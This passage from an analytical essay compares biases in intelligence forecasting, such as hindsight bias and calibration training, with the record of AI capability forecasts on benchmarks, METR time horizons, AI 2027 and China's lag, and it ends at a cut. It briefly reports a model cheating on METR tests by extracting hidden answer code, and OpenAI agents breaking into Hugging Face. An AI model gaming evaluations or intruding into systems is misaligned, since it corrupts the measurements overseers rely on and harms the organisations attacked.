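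People can reasonably learn from an outcome, so a higher estimate afterwards is not always a mistake. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. He also asked students to guess what people who had not been told the outcome would say, which is much the same task an official inquiry has. Their error was 8.7 points.

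Suppose the evidence before an attack justified a 25 percent forecast, and an analyst forecast 25 percent. An investigator with the same bias as the students would think the evidence had justified about 36 percent and conclude that the analyst had underestimated the danger by 11 points.

Analysts may remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall those estimates. After about two weeks, 67 percent of students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened. Among students asked after three to six months, the figure was 84 percent. The tendency to remember too low a probability for events that had not happened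 was much weaker. After an attack, analysts' testimony may therefore hide an underestimate that the written record would show. Investigators reading the evidence afterwards may also see an underestimate that never existed.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's 1975 study and two failed ones. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), found a medium-sized effect among 890 participants. Many other experiments have found hindsight bias, so the failures give more reason to doubt the effect's exact size than its existence.

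There is less evidence about intelligence analysts. In a chapter first published in 1978 and reissued by the CIA (1999), a CIA analyst describes asking several colleagues to recall numerical estimates they had made earlier. The results tended to agree with the student experiments, but he admits they were not clear-cut. He also reports that psychologists warned one group of students about hindsight bias and asked them to correct for it, but the students could not. He recommends that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable from the same information. If an inquiry could have explained a peaceful spring in the Falklands just as easily as an invasion, the evidence was probably not as clear as it looks now.

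### Training intelligence analysts

A longer course might teach analysts when to be confident. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested this idea with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. They practised on general knowledge questions, received their scores, and learned to imagine that an answer was wrong and explain why. They also learned to compare a bet that paid $1,000 if their answer was right with a spin of a wheel that paid $1,000 with a chance equal to their stated confidence. An analyst who preferred the wheel was supposed to lower her confidence.

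Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, and said how sure they were. They also estimated the populations of 20 cities, giving for each a range they were supposed to be 90 percent sure contained the true figure. At first they were overconfident about the ranges, which were too narrow, but underconfident on the true-or-false questions. The course greatly improved the ranges but made the analysts even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions.

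Analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident and did not improve their sense of when they were likely to be right. If they had tested only the ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success. The study had no comparison group, so practice or time may explain part of the change.

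This kind of training can widen an overly precise estimate of an enemy's missiles without making it less biased. Suppose an analyst estimates 80 to 120 missiles and the country has 140. If she learns to say 50 to 150, her range will contain the true number, but its midpoint will still be 100. The training could harm analysts who are already too cautious, as Canadian analysts were in their real forecasts.

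### From a survey to an agency

The officials in Friedman's survey had much less time, help and information than an intelligence agency has. The exercise, including feedback, took about twenty minutes, so they spent less than a minute on each statement. They worked alone, could not look up answers and had no secret evidence. Only about 2,500 of their judgements were forecasts, and most of the rest concerned facts that somebody already knew. They were even more overconfident in the forecasts, but those questions may have been harder.

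Friedman accepts that he measured intuition rather than finished analysis. He argues that first impressions still influence later judgements, and that leaders often decide without much analysis. The Bush administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. But review by colleagues could reduce the errors or make them worse, and he does not claim to know which is more common.

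The officials were assigned a wording at random, so the two groups should have been similar in knowledge and temperament, and we can be confident that the wording caused the difference in their answers. The effect on an agency's estimates also depends on how the agency words its questions. If each wording adds five points to the estimated probability of whatever it mentions, an agency that asks about the danger 80 percent of the time will overstate threats by three points on average, while one that asks about it 30 percent of the time will understate them by two. Secret evidence, enemy deception and fear of blame could all cause larger errors, and a survey about known facts includes none of them.

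An agency could run the same experiment on its own forecasts. It could randomly assign one of two opposite wordings to real questions, let analysts use their normal sources and review process, and score the answers later. This would show whether wording still affects forecasts in ordinary intelligence work. To find out whether it usually underestimates its adversaries, the agency would still have to score all the forecasts it normally makes.

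## AI capability forecasts compared with results

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than most intelligence estimates, because forecasters usually give a number and a date and the result is often public within a year or two. Many concern benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI models. Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than overestimated them. Some well-known predictions overestimated progress, and forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks have a mixed record.

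### Two early tests

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the highest score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The best system at the time scored about 7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters on the Hypermind platform expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was 68 percent. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

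The other two benchmarks tested whether systems could recognise deliberately altered images and identify actions in short videos. Forecasters slightly overestimated the score on altered images, expecting 70 percent when the result was 67, and slightly underestimated the score on videos, expecting 73 percent when the result was 75. The large errors were therefore in the forecasts about language models.

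Hypermind's interface may have contributed to the surprise, because it limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, as a contestant pointed out in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The contestant was still 90 percent sure that the MATH result would have exceeded the top of their own range without this limit, but was less sure about MMLU. In the second year, the MATH result fell inside Hypermind's range, but the MMLU result was again far above it. Steinhardt noted in *AI forecasting two years in* that these forecasters did worse than he did on MMLU, even though they had more information because they made their predictions a month after he published his.

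A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. When FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the 172 questions had been settled. Superforecasters had given the scores that AI systems achieved a probability of 9.3 percent on MATH, 7.2 percent on MMLU and 20.1 percent on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

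If we take each figure as the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Four independent figures as low as the superforecasters' would then occur by chance about one time in 600. But the four results were not independent, because the same improvement in language models was behind all of them. If we treat the four forecasts as one judgement with the superforecasters' average probability, 9.7 percent, a figure that low would occur by chance about one time in ten.

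The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or experts may be optimistic about whatever they work on.

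Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts were considerably more accurate than the individual ones, but they showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

### The expert panel

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those of AI company heads.

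Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model scored 33 percent on one set of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

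GPT-5.2's score is based on only 15 problems, of which it solved five, according to a note beneath the article. With so few problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for the score runs from about 15 to 58 percent. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast question also counts the best score on any set, so a lucky result can raise the answer but an unlucky one cannot lower it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a higher figure, 53 percent by the end of 2025. Both figures are well above the forecast, but the size of the error depends on which one is used.

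Another group of forecasters did better over the same year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of year-end scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) compared these forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. Their forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. They had just seen a new OpenAI model raise the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, which may have led them to expect large gains.

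The panel also forecast when AI would overtake the superforecasters. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had left much of what they said about the benchmark's significance out of its summary. In July 2026 FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were probably level. If parity counts, the superforecasters expected the change about two years too late. The statistician Nate Silver was much further off. According to FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future*, he predicted 10 to 15 years in a conversation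 with the economist Tyler Cowen, who said one or two.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

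METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. With t for the time a person needs, h for the 50 percent horizon and k for how steeply success falls with length, the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which this chance is 80 percent, and it equals h × 0.25^(1/k). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply a k of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about two-thirds of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

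Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80 percent horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR (2026) warned that a model's 80 percent horizon can fall even as the model gets better at long tasks. Suppose an improved GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 200 minutes, but solving more of the longest tasks had flattened its curve to a k of 0.6. Its 80 percent horizon would drop from 25 to 20 minutes, though it had become no worse at short tasks.

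When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this result was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months left in the year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), reads the same model's horizon as about 4 hours, which would put it above all three medians.

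The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months after the survey. That was the trend since 2019, but by the time of the survey several researchers thought the current doubling time was about four months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach 6.4 hours by the end of December. Todd, who sits on the panel, forecast 6 hours. The median expert may have expected progress to slow, or may not have worked out what the faster trend implied.

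The final answer will depend partly on how METR measures it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. Even with this larger set, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

Models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so METR had no reliable figure to compare with the forecasts.

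In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The panel's forecasts were about the old tests, so a time horizon measured on the new ones may not be comparable.

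### Hacking, biology and mathematics

The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. These rates correspond to 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth per year. Two later models exceeded both trends. They count as capability jumps because the institute had already stated those trends, whereas the shorter doubling time is only a revised estimate. Two models are too few to show whether the trend had become steeper again.

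Around the start of 2025, FRI also surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about whether AI would make man-made epidemics more likely. Most participants expected an AI system to match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments only after 2030. Tests by FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

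In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached the virologists' level. As with the Lugar survey's forecast of a nuclear attack, ten years without such an event would hardly test these figures. The participants clearly underestimated how soon AI would pass the test, but we do not know whether they underestimated the risk of an epidemic.

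The largest error may concern mathematics. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. The median expert on the expert panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd's own forecast was a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

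In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and Todd thinks that could take years. In November Zvi reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If either proof is correct, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

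Some people did expect it, including Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who made such a forecast in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very rapid progress. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind it, reported that every forecaster gave a substantial chance that AI would program better than the best humans by the end of 2027. That date has not arrived, but the scenario also made predictions for 2025.

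Several of these forecasts were too high. Commenters under tdo's post noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software faults. The best score rose from about 64 percent when the scenario appeared to about 75 percent, roughly half the predicted gain. One of the scenario's curves also put the 80 percent time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, but it had reached only 1.5 hours by April 2026.

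The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which it later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. Todd cites the group's later estimate of 70 to 90 percent and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts available. He points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later because they thought delays were more likely than even faster progress, so scoring the scenario as a median forecast exaggerates their error.

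The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

Business leaders and famous scientists have made simpler predictions that failed. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it was tracking, and judged four of them wrong:

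- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth prediction, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, which favours extreme ones, so a failure rate of four in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general. The verdict on Altman is also debatable, since he had written only that agents "may" join the workforce. Todd looked at company leaders more broadly and thinks they were only a little too optimistic. He estimates that things they promised in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

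### The scores side by side

The table covers forecasts people made before they knew the result. Forecasts of scores are medians unless the row gives a probability or concerns *AI 2027*.

| Question | Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | Hypermind | 13 percent | 50 percent | Too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | Hypermind | 57 percent | 68 percent | Too low |
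| Altered images, June 2022 | 2021 | Hypermind | 70 percent | 67 percent | Slightly too high |
| Video actions, June 2022 | 2021 | Hypermind | 73 percent | 75 percent | Slightly too low |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | FRI tournament, superforecasters | 2.3 percent chance | Reached July 2025 | Too low |
| The same | 2022 | FRI tournament, experts | 8.6 percent chance | Reached July 2025 | Too low |
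| Cybench, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62 percent | 82 percent | Too low |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60 percent | 73 percent | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40 percent | 41 percent | About right |
| AI matches top virologists on a laboratory test | Around January 2025 | FRI biology survey | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too late |
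| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85 percent | 75 percent | Too high |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2025 | April 2025 | *AI 2027*, one curve | 4 hours | At most 1.5 hours | Too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | November–December 2025 | FRI panel, experts | 14 percent | At least 33 percent | Too low |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | FRI panel, experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open |

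The questions in the last two rows are about the best result achieved by a deadline, so a forecast can prove too low at any time but too high only when the deadline passes. The same was true of the Olympiad question, which would still be open if no system had won. Scoring such forecasts early therefore overcounts underestimates, as with the unfinished weapons programmes.

This can't explain the results in the earlier rows, where the forecasts had fixed dates. But many of those results reflect the same improvement in language models. The benchmarks also come from people who wanted to track fast-moving abilities, so they aren't a random sample of everything AI might do.

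Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast trend continued. He also treated scores as if they rose in equal steps. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large an advance as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who expects a score of 10 percent to rise by the same two points, to 12, will be far too low, even with no opinion about whether AI is dangerous or overhyped.

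### Revised dates

Forecasters often change their minds before the event. This doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong, although commentators sometimes treat it as proof. On Metaculus, users moved the median date for the first general AI system from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s in a few years. No such system exists yet, so we can't tell which date was closer. When FRI repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, superforecasters' average answer had risen by 0.39 on a ten-level scale in nine months, but the question will stay open for another 14 years.

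Revisions to forecasts can also change direction. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 percent. A few months later, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported that successive new models had exceeded its author's expectations. Counting these revisions as results would show an overestimate in 2025 and an underestimate in 2026, even though fully automated AI research has not happened.

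In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's forecast dates slightly earlier again. The group's surprise does count as evidence, because it concerned models that already existed. So does the surprise in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), where a mid-January forecast of the 50 percent time horizon for the whole of 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March.

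### Benchmarks and real work

Forecasters who underestimated benchmarks also tended to underestimate AI's commercial growth, though by less. Todd reports that most of the panel expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. However, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

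Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says that none has appeared. They were about right on those questions, although they badly underestimated how capable AI would become.

Naam argues that people who treat benchmarks as forecasts of real work overestimate AI. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that their models complete 80 percent of real research tasks only when the tasks would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons he derives from a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times longer, at roughly nine hours and six hours. He estimates that the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

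The two sides of these ratios were measured differently. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it timed people who were skilled but new to the particular problem. METR had said that an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. An 80 percent standard is also hard to meet on messy work, because if one request in five is impossible as written, no model will meet it at any task length. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such requests and thinks his conclusions hold under other reasonable adjustments.

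The same data show rapid progress at a lower standard. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring the training of models to 25 percent for writing code that runs them. OpenAI cautions that its staff may change what they ask for as the models improve. If they give better models harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the models' ability rises.

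Tests of judgement support Naam's view. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index.

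Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research, by contrast, seem to have been too low. METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

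That result is hard to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, and the lower end matches the top of Greenblatt's forecast. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest.

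## Whether attack warnings are a guide to AI forecasting

Several explanations of surprise attacks depend on an opponent who benefits from being underestimated, and a company that trains AI models rarely does. So low forecasts of AI benchmark scores may not come from the same habit of mind as the underestimates that preceded famous surprise attacks.

### Timing and secrecy

In the example of 1,000 crises, attackers made the analyst's low forecasts too low by striking unprepared countries. AI developers have no such reason to finish a model when forecasters least expect it. They release models when the work is done or a competitor has acted, and giving a high score a 5 percent chance does not make that score more likely. If forecasts of AI progress are regularly too low, the cause must be something else, such as forecasters adjusting slowly to a faster trend.

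A warning about AI could still be self-defeating if it persuaded developers to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an industry slowdown in September 2026, while METR was reviewing Anthropic's data. METR found that the company's progress had accelerated up to October, so his call had not yet made forecasts of fast progress look wrong.

The analogy works better for secrecy. METR's review covered three Anthropic models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. An outsider who judged Anthropic by its released models in early November was therefore up to four months behind.

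The unreleased models also changed the estimated rate of progress. According to Infobae, Anthropic had published a speedup of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR arrived at 1.9 because it included these newer models. Zvi argues that results from the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the internal results rule this out.

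A constant delay between training and release would make outsiders underestimate the best existing model, but not the rate of progress. They would underestimate the rate only if the delay were growing. Forecasters also need to know whether a question concerns the best public model or the best model anywhere, since the correct answers can differ by months.

Anthropic's stated reasons for secrecy differ from an attacker's. The company cut details from METR's report because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, since they want to impress customers and investors.

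AI systems can also carry out attacks themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. But this is a single case, chosen because the attack happened.

### Jumps and trends

The word "jump" is more useful for a gain that exceeds a trend stated in advance than for any impressive new model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, provides such a trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch found that date by trying 5,000 possible turning points and keeping the one where two connected straight lines fitted best. The 90 percent range for the turning point runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the data extend to December 2025,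 so nobody could have known the new trend when it began.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and for other models. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and the others had improved by 6 points a year.

These lines show what would have counted as a jump at the time. On the slower trend, a record-setting model in mid-December 2024 had a 90 percent chance of scoring between 129 and 139. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored 143, which would have been a jump. Its smaller predecessor, o1-mini, scored 137 in September, which would not have been a jump because it was just inside the range for that date. This is only an illustration, because Epoch calculated the slower trend in 2026, using models released as late as February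 2025.

Progress since then has been fairly steady. All 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 scored within the 90 percent range. Epoch fitted the line to those same models, so this isn't a test either, but its ranges for later dates do provide a test. A record-setting model released on 31 December 2026 should score between 166.2 and 176.3. A higher score would be a jump and a lower one a shortfall. Even if the trend continues, about one record in 20 should score above its range, so a single jump would be weak evidence of a new trend.

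If a forecaster kept expecting progress of 6 points a year after it had risen to 14, her forecasts would be 8 points too low after one year and 16 after two. They could become accurate again once she noticed the change. A study that covered only those two years might mistake her slow adjustment for a lasting tendency to underestimate AI.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not equal a rise from 150 to 160. It adds that METR's time horizon, which also sped up in 2024, may share the index's measurement errors and so may not be independent confirmation. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed a clear acceleration. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* cautions that a real acceleration may be gradual, with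 no single turning point.

### Estimates of China's lag

The closest parallel to the historical cases is one country's estimate of a rival's AI. As with the Soviet bomb, Americans want to know how long their lead will last, and the rival may hide its progress or exaggerate it.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. A week later the American chip maker Nvidia lost about a sixth of its market value. Like a fall in bond prices when a war breaks out, this drop does not by itself show that investors had misjudged the odds. R1 scored 140 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and o1, released that December. METR's time horizons also put R1 between OpenAI's models from those two months.

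Some prominent Westerners had expected a much longer lag. Eric Schmidt told ABC News in December 2024 that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up in the previous six months. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model at that time was about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months old. So he had first greatly overestimated the lag and then underestimated it. This is only one person's account, and he was recalling the old estimate from memory. A proper test would need many estimates that analysts wrote down before R1, including those no longer quoted.

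People who concluded from R1 that China was about to catch up were wrong too. By December 2025 no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released that April, according to Epoch AI. Epoch calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average.

Epoch's later scores, which run to 1 September 2026, allow a similar check on each American record since reasoning models appeared.

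| American record | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6 |
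| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None yet | More than 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | None yet | More than 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | None yet | More than 2 |

A two-year forecast would have been too long for all ten records that a Chinese model has matched. The typical lag is about seven months when the time-to-event method is used to include the three unmatched records. The lag for any single record is less certain, because most scores have margins of error of two or three points. Qwen3 Thinking, for example, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.1 points.

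Other estimates from 2025 and 2026 cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by three months on average. For the first months of 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the estimated lag depends on how one converts scores into time.

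*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put open models' lag behind the best closed models in hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI warned that its results cover hacking alone and do not predict whether open models will repeat the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It also noted that its tests may slightly understate what the open models can do, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

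China's lag can look quite different on different tests. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's general index, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. gleech raises the possibility that Chinese models do less well on unfamiliar tasks, in which case public benchmarks would make the lag look shorter than it is. Unreleased models on both sides add to the uncertainty.

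### Scoring every benchmark

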